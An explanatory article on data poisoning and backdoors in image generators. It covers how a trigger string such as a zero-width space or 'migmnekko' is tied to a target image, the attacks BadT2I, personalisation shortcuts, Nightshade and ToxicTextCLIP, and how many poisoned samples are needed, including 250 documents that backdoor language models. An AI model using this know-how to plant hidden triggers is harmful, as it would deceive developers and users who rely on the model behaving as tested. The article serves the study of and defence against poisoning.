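# Data poisoning and hidden triggers in image generators: how a string is tied to an unwanted image, and why it is hard to remove

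## How does an image generator learn from captions, and what is a backdoor?

A text-to-image generator is a machine learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train it on image-caption pairs, often collected from the web. Data poisoning means adding or altering training pairs so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. One possible result is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary prompts but produces an output the attacker chose when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger.

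An image generator with a backdoor can draw dogs correctly until someone adds a zero-width space, a character that is invisible on screen, to the front of a prompt about a dog. The prompt looks the same, but the generator draws a cat. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) built such a model from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. When the prompt included the hidden character, the model drew a cat about two times in three.

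### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first converts the prompt to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "I love diffusion" becomes four tokens: "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". The split depends on character codes, not on how the characters look. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) gives the example of the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letter o, which look alike but have different codes, so a machine treats them as different characters. The zero-width space also has a code, so it reaches the model even though readers can't see it.

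A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each token's meaning in context. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, an earlier model trained to match images with their captions.

The picture begins as random noise, and a denoising network cleans it up in steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampling procedure subtracts part of that estimate and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Doing this on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, used a separate network to compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent representation. The denoising network works on that grid,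 and a decoder then expands the result into a picture.

The prompt enters the picture through cross-attention, a kind of layer that recurs throughout the denoising network. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, each such layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each region's query matches each token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. Softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives a mix of all the tokens' values in those proportions. The weights determine which parts of the prompt influence which parts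 of the picture, as the survey *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains. Even a token that means nothing to a human reader gets a key and a value, and whether it changes the picture depends on what the network learned to do with it.

### What the training loss rewards

Training runs the process backwards. The developer's program takes one pair, compresses the image into its latent representation $z$, and encodes the caption as $c$. It picks a random step $t$ and a random noise pattern $\epsilon$, and blends the two:

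$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero as $t$ rises, so $z_t$ is nearly clean at early steps and nearly pure noise at late ones. The network sees $z_t$, $t$ and $c$, and has to say which noise went in. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2\,\right]$$

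$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ for its prediction of the noise. The double bars with the square give the squared distance between the predicted and true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pairs, noise patterns and steps. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoising network. In Stable Diffusion, according to Zhai and colleagues, the text encoder is trained beforehand, and this loss is used to train only the denoising network.

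The formula includes the caption because it helps the network guess. When noise hides almost all of an image, the words "a dog on a beach" are the best available clue to what is underneath. The network can also lower its loss by treating any other string that regularly accompanies one kind of image as a clue. Poisoning exploits the fact that nothing in the formula checks whether a caption is true or whether a string means anything.

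At generation time, most systems use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). The network predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler uses $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$. A scale $s$ above one exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which improves image quality but reduces variety. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) treats this trade-off as standard practice for diffusion models. The scale also multiplies whatever a trigger contributes to the difference between the two predictions.

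Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Nightshade*, a study of poisoning, that almost all state-of-the-art generators of the time used latent diffusion. SDXL, the larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, also uses it, with a denoising network three times the size and a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). Researchers were still studying backdoors in diffusion models in February 2026, when *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) proposed a defence. It is less clear how many commercial generators in 2026 use latent diffusion. Where a company has not published its architecture, results from Stable Diffusion apply to its generator only by analogy.

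### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Some poisoning changes what a model draws for an ordinary word. Shan and colleagues paired captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats, until the model drew a cat for "a large dog driving a car" and for every other prompt with a dog in it. This attack has no trigger, so anyone who types the word sees the result. Other poisoning degrades the whole model. When the same team ran 250 of these attacks on SDXL, each aimed at a different prompt, the model stopped producing meaningful images. They offer the method to artists and publishers as a deterrent against companies that scrape their work without permission, and obvious damage is acceptable, even useful, for that purpose.

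Struppek and colleagues class a backdoor as a special case of targeted poisoning, in which a predefined trigger activates a hidden behaviour while the model performs about as well as before on everything else. Testing with ordinary prompts would soon expose a model that draws cats when asked for dogs, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the trigger string.

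Triggers take many forms, and so do targets, the outputs the attacker wants. The table gives four examples from the attacks that *Backdoor Sentinel* used to test its defence. The table's versions of BadT2I, the attack by Zhai and colleagues, add a small picture to the image instead of swapping an animal.

| Attack | Trigger | Target | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, token version | a zero-width space | an inserted image patch | part of the image |
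| BadT2I, sentence version | "I like this photo." | an inserted image patch | part of the image |
| VillanBKD | "migmnekko" | a picture of a hacker | the whole image |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful dog" | a zebra in place of the dog | one object |

The zero-width space and "migmnekko" are rare triggers because their tokens, alone or in that combination, hardly occur in ordinary captions. Rarity helps the attacker because users can accidentally activate a trigger made of everyday words. A model that generates a zebra whenever a prompt asks for a beautiful dog is also not very different from one that has learned the wrong meaning for those words.

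Backdoors are older than text-to-image models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) backdoored language models to classify a scathing film review as positive when it contained the string "cf". Researchers backdoored older types of image generator from 2020, and in November 2022 Struppek and colleagues published what they describe as the first backdoor attacks on text-to-image synthesis.

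### Who the attacker is

How alarming a result is depends largely on what the attacker had to control. The attacker who can plant a backdoor with the least control is a data supplier, who puts images and captions on the web and hopes that a developer collects them. Shan and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who can add a small number of pairs, compose their images and captions freely, and practise on an open model, but has no control over the victim's training process or the finished product. The size of the collections helps the attacker. Developers have trained on 500 million to 5 billion scraped images, and according to Shan and colleagues they typically remove only pairs whose captions are too thin or that an automated model rates as a poor match.

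Someone who supplies a finished model, or a component or add-on for one, has far more freedom. The attacker can download a clean generator, alter it with any training method, and upload the result under a name that resembles the original. Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes the same route for diffusion models with visual triggers. In one example, a pair of blue eyeglasses triggered an image of a cat. Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on those experiments, notes there that the attacker needs only the trained model, not the original training data.

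Someone who can only write prompts cannot plant a backdoor, but can look for wordings that get past the safeguards of an unaltered model. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Jindong Gu, 2024) discusses this as jailbreaking. Backdoors also depend on prompts, because somebody has to send the trigger. The sender may be the attacker, who wants a forbidden picture from a service that would otherwise filter it, or an unsuspecting user. Struppek and colleagues point out that a malicious tool for improving prompts could add the trigger to the user's prompt.

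Papers on "data poisoning" can assume different attackers. Zhai and colleagues use the phrase in their title, but their attacker runs the training and adds a second term to the loss that keeps the model close to a clean copy on ordinary prompts. Their cat results are therefore evidence of what a dishonest model supplier can do, and much weaker evidence of what someone who only uploads pictures can do. Shan and colleagues note that the earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models they review assumed access to the denoising steps or the training loss, while their own attack needs only data. But their attack has no trigger, so the two studies don't show whether data alone can plant one.

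### How researchers measure a backdoor

The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that yield the target. Each picture has to be classified as a hit or a miss, and some are classified wrongly. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each type of backdoor. The one for objects such as cats and dogs was right a little over 90% of the time, and those for patches and styles over 95%. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark that compares attacks and defences, uses the multimodal model GPT-4o and also a ready-made classifier, which counts a hit when its label for the picture is on a list drawn up for the target. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers therefore means little. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could capture how a poisoned generator behaves. One of the measures they used instead is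 how much more similar the text encoder's vectors for different prompts become when all the prompts contain the trigger.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures whether the model still generates good images. An image-recognition network extracts numerical features from a large set of generated images and a set of real ones, and FID is the distance between the two distributions of features, so lower is better. Zhai and colleagues generated images for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and the clean Stable Diffusion model scored 12.97. The score depends heavily on the comparison set. One model in a study by Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out test images, so FID values are worth comparing within a study but seldom between studies. Backdoor researchers compute FID on prompts without the trigger. If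 a backdoored model's FID stays near the clean value, the model still generates good images for ordinary prompts, which also keeps the backdoor well hidden.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Zhai and colleagues compute it twice for each picture that a triggered prompt produces, once against the target text (with "cat") and once against the prompt as the user wrote it (with "dog"). A working backdoor raises the first score and lowers the second. *BackdoorDM* also applies the score to 1,000 ordinary MS-COCO captions, to check that the model still follows clean prompts. Unlike the success rate, the CLIP score varies by degree, so it can reflect a partial change from dog to cat.

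## How does a poisoned pair tie an arbitrary string to an image?

The ordinary training loss is enough to tie a string to an image. The loss is a squared error, which is lowest on average when the guess is the mean of the possible answers. For example, if half the measurements are 0 and half are 10, the best single guess is 5. For a given noisy image, step and caption, the network therefore does best by predicting an average over the training images with that caption.

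Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, because $z_t$ is a known blend of the two. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write the best possible prediction of the clean image as a weighted average of the training images. Their formula has no captions. Adding a caption $c$ limits the sum to the images $z_i$ whose caption $c_i$ is $c$. In the notation of the previous section, it becomes

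$$\hat{z}(z_t,t,c)=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c} w_i\,z_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\right)}{\sum_{j:\,c_j=c}\exp\left(-\frac{\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_j\|^2}{2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\right)}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and images that better match the noisy input get larger weights. When the input is almost pure noise, the weights are nearly equal, so the prediction is close to the plain average of all images with that caption. As the noise clears, the weight shifts to the few images that the half-finished picture resembles.

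Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned pairs to a training collection. All the images show the target, and the caption is a string that occurs nowhere else. The attacker's images then make up the whole average for that string. If the attacker instead uses a word that also has a million clean pairs, the same 250 images make up 250/1,000,250 of the average, or 0.025%. Starting from noise, the sampler would move toward what the million clean images have in common, and the poisoned images would gain weight later only if the picture happened to resemble them. Adding a billion pairs with other captions would change neither share.

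In most published attacks, the trigger is part of a longer caption. The formula treats each caption as a single unit, but a network computes its prediction from token vectors, and many captions share tokens. If captions about dogs, beaches and trains all contain the same string and are paired with the target, they have little else in common, so the network can lower its loss on all of them by linking the string to the target.

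### Where the average misleads

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network that reached the exact optimum of its training objective could only reproduce its training images. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes sampling from this optimum as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. Working generators also produce new images. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and another of the same kind on 1,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. The first network produced no copies, while 92.2% of the second network's images were copies.

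The length of training also matters. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the losses on training and unseen images fell together at first, and the networks began to copy only later. If training stops before copying begins, the network never reaches the average in the formula.

The formula is more accurate when the image is very noisy. Dodson and colleagues compared their two networks with the exact average over the 1,000 images. All three made similar predictions at high noise levels but differed at medium levels, where the copying also appeared. When the team replaced the 1,000-image network with the 50,000-image network at medium levels only, copying fell from 92.2% to zero. These networks didn't use captions. If the result carries over to text-to-image models, the average is most accurate at high noise levels, where the caption is the main clue to the picture.

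The gap between the formula and real networks matters more when the attacker wants one fixed picture, because the network then has to copy that picture. An attacker who wants cats in place of dogs only needs the network to learn what the poisoned pictures have in common, which it does before it learns to copy individual pictures.

Experiments with meaningless labels test the argument more directly. Gu and colleagues trained a network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found no copies among the images it generated. When they attached random labels to the training images, more than 65% of the generated images were copies. The averaging argument explains this, because even a meaningless label shrinks the group of images over which the network averages. But these experiments used small images with class labels, not captions.

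The evidence from text is more mixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports on Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned with several kinds of caption, from one fixed caption for every image to a unique sequence of six random tokens for each. More varied captions generally led to more copying, and the study concludes that highly specific captions "act like keys into the memory of the diffusion model". But the random sequences did not produce the most copying, and captions worked best as keys when they were also related to the image. An arbitrary string can therefore serve as a key, but it tends to be less effective than a descriptive caption.

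### Rare strings in language models and in DreamBooth

Kurita and colleagues argued for rare triggers in their 2020 work on language models. They pointed out that a common word could activate the attack by accident, and that later training would probably overwrite the word's new role. They chose five strings, "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. Training on the victim's own data does little to correct a string that rarely appears in it.

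Their attacker supplied finished weights rather than training data, so could edit the model directly. Before training the backdoor, the team replaced each trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words associated with the target class. For positive film reviews, these would be words like "great" and "amazing". With a trigger added, the model classified 100% of negative reviews as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 92.9% to 92.3%.

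The names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, also worked in every case, so a trigger does not have to be gibberish. But company names are presumably uncommon in film reviews, so this is little evidence of whether common words like "good" or "film" would work. A trigger's rarity can also help a defender find it. Kurita and colleagues measured how often each word changed the model's classification and plotted this against the word's frequency. On two of their three tasks, the triggers stood out as rare words with an implausibly strong effect.

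DreamBooth, a method developed at Google, uses rare strings legitimately, to put a particular dog, backpack or vase into new pictures. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) took three to five photographs of a subject and gave them all the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare identifier. They then trained an existing generator a little further on these pairs. When a prompt contained the identifier, the generator could then produce that dog in scenes that weren't in the photographs, such as sitting in a bucket or getting a haircut.

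English words such as "unique" and "special" worked less well as identifiers, because the model had to detach them from their existing meanings before it could attach them to the subject. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is also a poor choice, because the tokenizer may split it into single characters, with which the model already has strong associations. The identifier therefore needs rare tokens, which a string may lack even if it looks odd to a person. Ruiz and colleagues looked up rare tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary and converted short sequences of them back into text.

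The ordinary noun in the caption also matters. "Dog" lets the model draw on what it has already learned about dogs, such as how they sit and run, so the few photographs only have to show what is distinctive about this particular dog. With the wrong noun, or none, training took longer and the results were worse.

Even with the right noun, the model slowly lost the ability to draw other dogs, a problem known as language drift. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures from the plain prompt "a dog". They then added a second term to the loss that penalised the new model for denoising those pictures badly under the same prompt. The pictures gave the model ordinary examples of "dog" to balance the handful of new photographs.

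### The same method with mismatched pictures

Personalisation becomes a backdoor when the photographs do not match the noun in the caption. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) paired captions such as "[V] car" with four to six pictures of the same dog. Their attacker also controls the training and publishes the finished model.

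One study compared triggers made of new tokens with triggers made of existing ones. For new tokens, it used Textual Inversion, a personalisation method that adds an entry to the tokenizer's dictionary and learns a vector for it while the denoising network stays frozen. For existing tokens, it used DreamBooth. The tokenizer splits "[V]" into "[", "V" and "]", and training changes the denoising network but not the text encoder.

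A new token keeps the backdoor from affecting prompts that don't contain the trigger, because the new vector never reaches the denoising network and the network itself has not changed. This works even for a phrase made of common words. With Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" received a new dictionary entry and produced the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their old vectors and meanings. The separation was slightly less complete with a single new token. After Huang and colleagues tied "[V]" to a particular can, the prompt "[V] car" produced cars with a texture similar to the can's.

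When the team trained DreamBooth on "[V] car" with pictures of a dog, the model linked the dog mostly to "[V]", and the sample pictures for "car" and "dog" looked normal. When the trigger was "beautiful car", prompts containing only "beautiful" or only "car" also produced the wrong images. Ruiz and colleagues' explanation for their identifiers fits these results better than averaging alone. "[V]" has little existing meaning for the training to undo, while "beautiful" and "car" have a lot. Averaging alone doesn't explain why the link to "[V]" was stronger than the link to "car", since the two appeared together in every poisoned caption.

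The measurements suggest that DreamBooth attacks damage ordinary words more than the sample pictures show. In the conference version of the study, Huang and colleagues asked each backdoored model for 100 ordinary pictures of each of seven objects and had CLIP classify them. CLIP recognised every car drawn by a clean model. After the DreamBooth attack that tied "[V] car" to a dog, it recognised only 15% of the pictures for "car" as cars. Across ten models attacked with DreamBooth, the averages were 21% for cars and 6% for fridges, compared with 99% for both with Textual Inversion. The attack may have tied the unwanted image to the rare identifier, but this did not protect the ordinary words. Ruiz and colleagues had already found that using a wrong noun makes language drift worse, and this attack uses one deliberately.

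Textual Inversion also succeeded more often, at least 99% of the time for all ten combinations of trigger and target. DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues came close to testing the averaging argument directly. They kept the number of training pictures at six but replaced some of the dogs with ordinary cars from the clean model, and paired all six pictures with the trigger "[V] car". They measured how often the trigger produced a dog.

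| Dogs among the six pictures | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 73% | 3% |
| 5 | 98% | 15% |
| 6 | 100% | 77% |

Competing pictures weakened the tie, as the argument predicts, but the effect was closer to a threshold than to a proportion. After seeing three dogs and three cars, neither method drew a dog half the time, as a model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would. The threshold also depended on the noun. With "[V] fridge" as the trigger, DreamBooth drew a dog 60% of the time with three dogs in the training data and 100% with four. Each figure comes from only 100 pictures, so small differences could be due to chance, but a jump from 1% to 75% is unlikely to be.

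### BadT2I: a second loss to hide the backdoor

BadT2I, the attack by Zhai and colleagues that produced the cats in the previous section, starts from a trained Stable Diffusion model and continues its training with a loss in two parts:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{normal}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance, and the main experiments weighted both parts equally. The second part is the term that keeps the model close to a clean copy on ordinary prompts:

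$$L_{\text{normal}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat{\epsilon}(z_t,t,c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the prediction of the clean copy, whose weights stay frozen. DreamBooth's second term has the same purpose but uses pictures generated by the old model, while BadT2I uses the old model's predictions directly.

The backdoor part of the loss depends on the target. For a pixel target, Zhai and colleagues pasted a small picture into the upper left corner of the training images, added the trigger to the captions and applied the ordinary training loss. For an object target, they took 250 captioned pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They trained the network to match the clean copy's prediction for the same picture under its original caption. For a style target, they trained it to match the clean copy's prediction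 for the caption with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added.

With object and style targets, the network only has to learn to treat one caption as if it were another, and the clean copy provides the correct response. The attacker's examples don't have to teach it what a cat or a watercolour looks like.

The results for all eight targets are below. For comparison, the clean model's FID was 12.97.

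| Kind of target | What the trigger produces | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | a patch showing a landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Pixel | a patch showing a line-drawn face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Pixel | a patch showing the letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object | a cat in place of a dog | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object | a bicycle in place of a motorbike | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style | a black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
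| Style | a watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style | an oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

FID changed by at most half a point, and it improved slightly for the two object targets. Pixel targets were easier to plant than the others, leveling off after 2,000 training steps, compared with 8,000 for objects and styles. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that diffusion models learn pixel patterns faster than meanings. A patch also looks the same in every picture, while a cat has to fit the pose and surroundings that the rest of the prompt describes.

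One model can hold several backdoors. The team planted a patch, a cat and a black-and-white style in the same model, each with its own rare trigger. The attacks succeeded 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9% of the time, respectively, close to the rates for the separate attacks. FID rose to 13.49. The similar success rates fit the averaging argument, because the model learns strings that never occur together from different training examples.

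### What the trigger does inside the model

Cross-attention maps give some idea of how the trigger changes the picture. Zhai and colleagues mapped which image regions gave the trigger the most weight while the model generated a picture for the prompt "A dog runs across the field". With the pixel backdoor, the trigger's weight was concentrated on the patch area. With the object backdoor, it was on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. With the style backdoor, it spread over the whole picture.

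Later work gives a reason to read such maps with care. Stable Diffusion's text encoder always outputs 77 vectors. It adds an end marker after the prompt and, in version 1.4, which Zhai and colleagues used, fills the remaining places with copies of that marker. The encoder passes information forward along the prompt, so the vectors for these markers summarise the words before them. In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) studied 458 prompts that make version 1.4 reproduce a training image. When they blanked out the vectors for the prompt's own words, the picture stayed similar, scoring 0.42 on a measure where they count anything above 0.5 as a match. When they kept those vectors and blanked out the ones for the end marker and its copies, the score fell to 0.04.

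Kim and No did not test backdoors. But a trigger at the front of the prompt can influence every vector after it, and a map of the trigger's own vector would miss any influence that reaches the picture through the end marker. The maps show that the trigger's vector acts in sensible places, but not that it accounts for all, or even most, of the trigger's effect on the picture.

The object backdoor also affected words it was not trained on. Zhai and colleagues chose training captions containing "dog", "dogs", "cat" and "cats", but when they typed the trigger and "puppy", the model drew a kitten. They conclude that the backdoor works on meanings and not just on a mapping between words. This is plausible because the clean copy's predictions, which they used in training, already relate puppies to dogs and kittens to cats. However, their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they give no success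 rate for related words.

### A trigger made of common words

Most attacks on image generators at the time used rare tokens, and Zhai and colleagues wanted to know whether everyday words would also work. They first used the simplest training method to create a pixel backdoor with the trigger "I love diffusion". The backdoor worked, but the patch it adds to images also appeared for prompts that contained only some of the trigger's words.

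The leak occurs because the phrase's four tokens always appear together in the poisoned captions, and always with the patch. A network can lower its loss by responding to any one of these tokens, and training on those captions doesn't penalize it for responding to only part of the phrase. A zero-width space avoids the problem because it has no parts that appear in ordinary prompts.

To fix the leak, the team added counterexamples to the part of the loss that preserves normal behaviour. They inserted fragments of the phrase into half of the captions and put the complete phrase somewhere other than the start in the other half. The clean copy's predictions for these captions contain no patch, so the network had to learn a narrower rule. Afterwards, the patch appeared only when the whole phrase came at the start of the prompt. Like the puppy result, this finding is based on sample pictures, not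 measured rates.

The repair weakens a simple reading of the averaging argument, that a good trigger has to be rare. Common words can work if the attacker also supplies examples that separate the trigger from its parts. A rare trigger is easier to use because it gets the same separation without those examples.

### What carries over to someone who only supplies data

BadT2I needed 500 selected pairs for an object target. Later personalisation attacks needed only a few pictures and had a more specific target, such as one particular dog instead of any dog. Huang and colleagues report a 99.3% success rate for their new-token method and 69.4% for BadT2I. However, the 69.4% equals the average of BadT2I's two object scores in the table above, which come from a different classifier and different objects, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

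Both attacks require control of the training, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have. The object and style versions of BadT2I need the frozen clean copy even to create the backdoor, so their success rates are weak evidence of what poisoned pairs could do alone. The new-token method also needs an entry in the tokenizer's dictionary, which a data supplier can't add.

The pixel version is more relevant because its backdoor part is the ordinary loss on altered pairs. Zhai and colleagues also tried it without the second loss, mixing poisoned pairs into the training data at various rates. The patch came closer to the intended one as the poisoned share grew. At the same number of training steps, this plain poisoning always gave worse images on ordinary prompts and a less accurate patch than the version with both losses. The experiment shows that altered pairs can plant a trigger under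 the standard loss. But unlike a supplier of web data, the team controlled the share of poisoned pairs, the length of training and the choice of starting model, which could already generate images.

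## How many poisoned pairs are needed, and who could supply them?

An attacker who can only supply data has to make and place every poisoned pair, so the number of pairs matters to them. Researchers often report the poisoned share of the training set instead, which depends on the size of the set. For example, 250 pairs are 25% of a collection of 1,000 but only 0.00005% of a collection of 500 million.

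Poisoning a web-scale collection looks impractical when measured by the share of data required. Shan and colleagues cite earlier research in which backdoors in image classifiers required poisoning more than 5% of the training data, and an attack on diffusion models that poisoned half the training data. Even 1% of a web-scale collection would be millions of pictures.

If the averaging argument is right, the poisoned share of the collection is the wrong measure. The number of poisoned pairs needed for an ordinary word should grow with the number of clean pairs for that word, but for a string that nobody else uses, it should stay about the same as the collection grows.

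### A near-constant number in language models

The most thorough test of the first prediction used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network). They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. To make the models write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each contained an extract from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

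The team considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the share fell more than twentyfold while the result stayed about the same.

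In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already seen. Models learn in batches, groups of examples that together produce one update to the weights. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. When they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

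The figure of 250 may not apply to image generators. Gibberish is an easy target because any random tokens will do, while someone attacking an image generator usually wants a particular object or picture. The German experiment had a more specific target, but it started from a model that was already half trained.

A poisoned document also provides more training signal than a poisoned pair. The language model predicts hundreds of random tokens after the trigger, and each one contributes to the loss, whereas an image generator trains on one noise pattern at one step each time it processes a pair.

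Another difference is that a language model can adjust its own vectors for the trigger as it trains on the poisoned documents. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder stays frozen, so the denoising network has to learn a response to whatever vectors the encoder already produces for the string. The general pattern may still hold for images, but a proper test would require training several generators from scratch on collections of different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned pairs.

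### A rare word in CLIP's training data

CLIP is a closer comparison because it learns from image-caption pairs and supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on one million pairs from either CC3M or YFCC, two public collections. For one attack, they gave each of 20 boat pictures five captions about other things and added the rare string "zx" to each caption. This produced 100 poisoned pairs, about 0.01% of the data. Because the captions described different things, "zx" was the main thing they had in common.

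The team then used the models to search a set of test pictures, adding "zx" to each search text. A picture of a boat ranked first 92.7% of the time with the CC3M model and 70.6% with the YFCC model, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. The rates fell to 72.1% and 50.5% when the team added the trigger to randomly chosen captions instead of ones they had selected and rewritten.

Someone who supplies only data can tie a rare string to a kind of picture with about 100 poisoned pairs. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the model's design and can't control which pairs the developer collects. They also point out that a trigger in a caption survives compression and cropping, which can damage a visual trigger.

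The experiment is weaker evidence about larger collections. The team varied the number of poisoned pairs but kept the collection at one million, while the original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. Their models also went through the data ten times, so each poisoned pair could change the weights ten times. CLIP also ranks pictures rather than drawing them. An encoder that places "zx" close to boats might lead a generator to draw boats, but Yao and colleagues didn't connect their encoders to a generator.

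### How many clean pictures compete for an ordinary word

Shan and colleagues tested the second prediction on image generators. They argue that even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures for any one word, which they call concept sparsity. They counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million pairs that developers often use to train open generators. "Dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions and "alien" in 0.0087%. Over 92% of the nouns each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000.

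Pictures for related words also compete with the poisoned ones. "Sculpture" appears in only 0.032% of captions, but it and words with similar meanings together appear in 0.98%. Shan and colleagues say that a concept generally has training pictures "on the order of thousands", but popular words have more. "Alien", the rarest of ten popular words they list, has about 52,000.

Their simplest attack used mismatched pairs, such as dog captions with cat pictures. In one test, they trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on one million pairs and attacked 121 words for objects and styles. Each word had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs. With 500 mismatched pairs, CLIP no longer recognised the requested object or style in 77% of the generated pictures. With 1,000, this rose to 92%.

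They also trained three finished generators, including SDXL, further on 100,000 new pairs each. These models had already learned each word from an average of 986,000 related clean pairs, yet attacks with 750 mismatched pairs succeeded 85% of the time, and attacks with 1,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This does not show that hundreds of times more clean data hardly matters, because the models had seen those 986,000 pairs in earlier training, and the poisoned pairs competed directly only with the new data. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, so 100,000 new pairs would include only about 100 that mention a dog. The poisoned pairs probably outnumbered these several times over. The test is good evidence about updating a finished generator with a modest amount of new data, but weak evidence about training one from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs.

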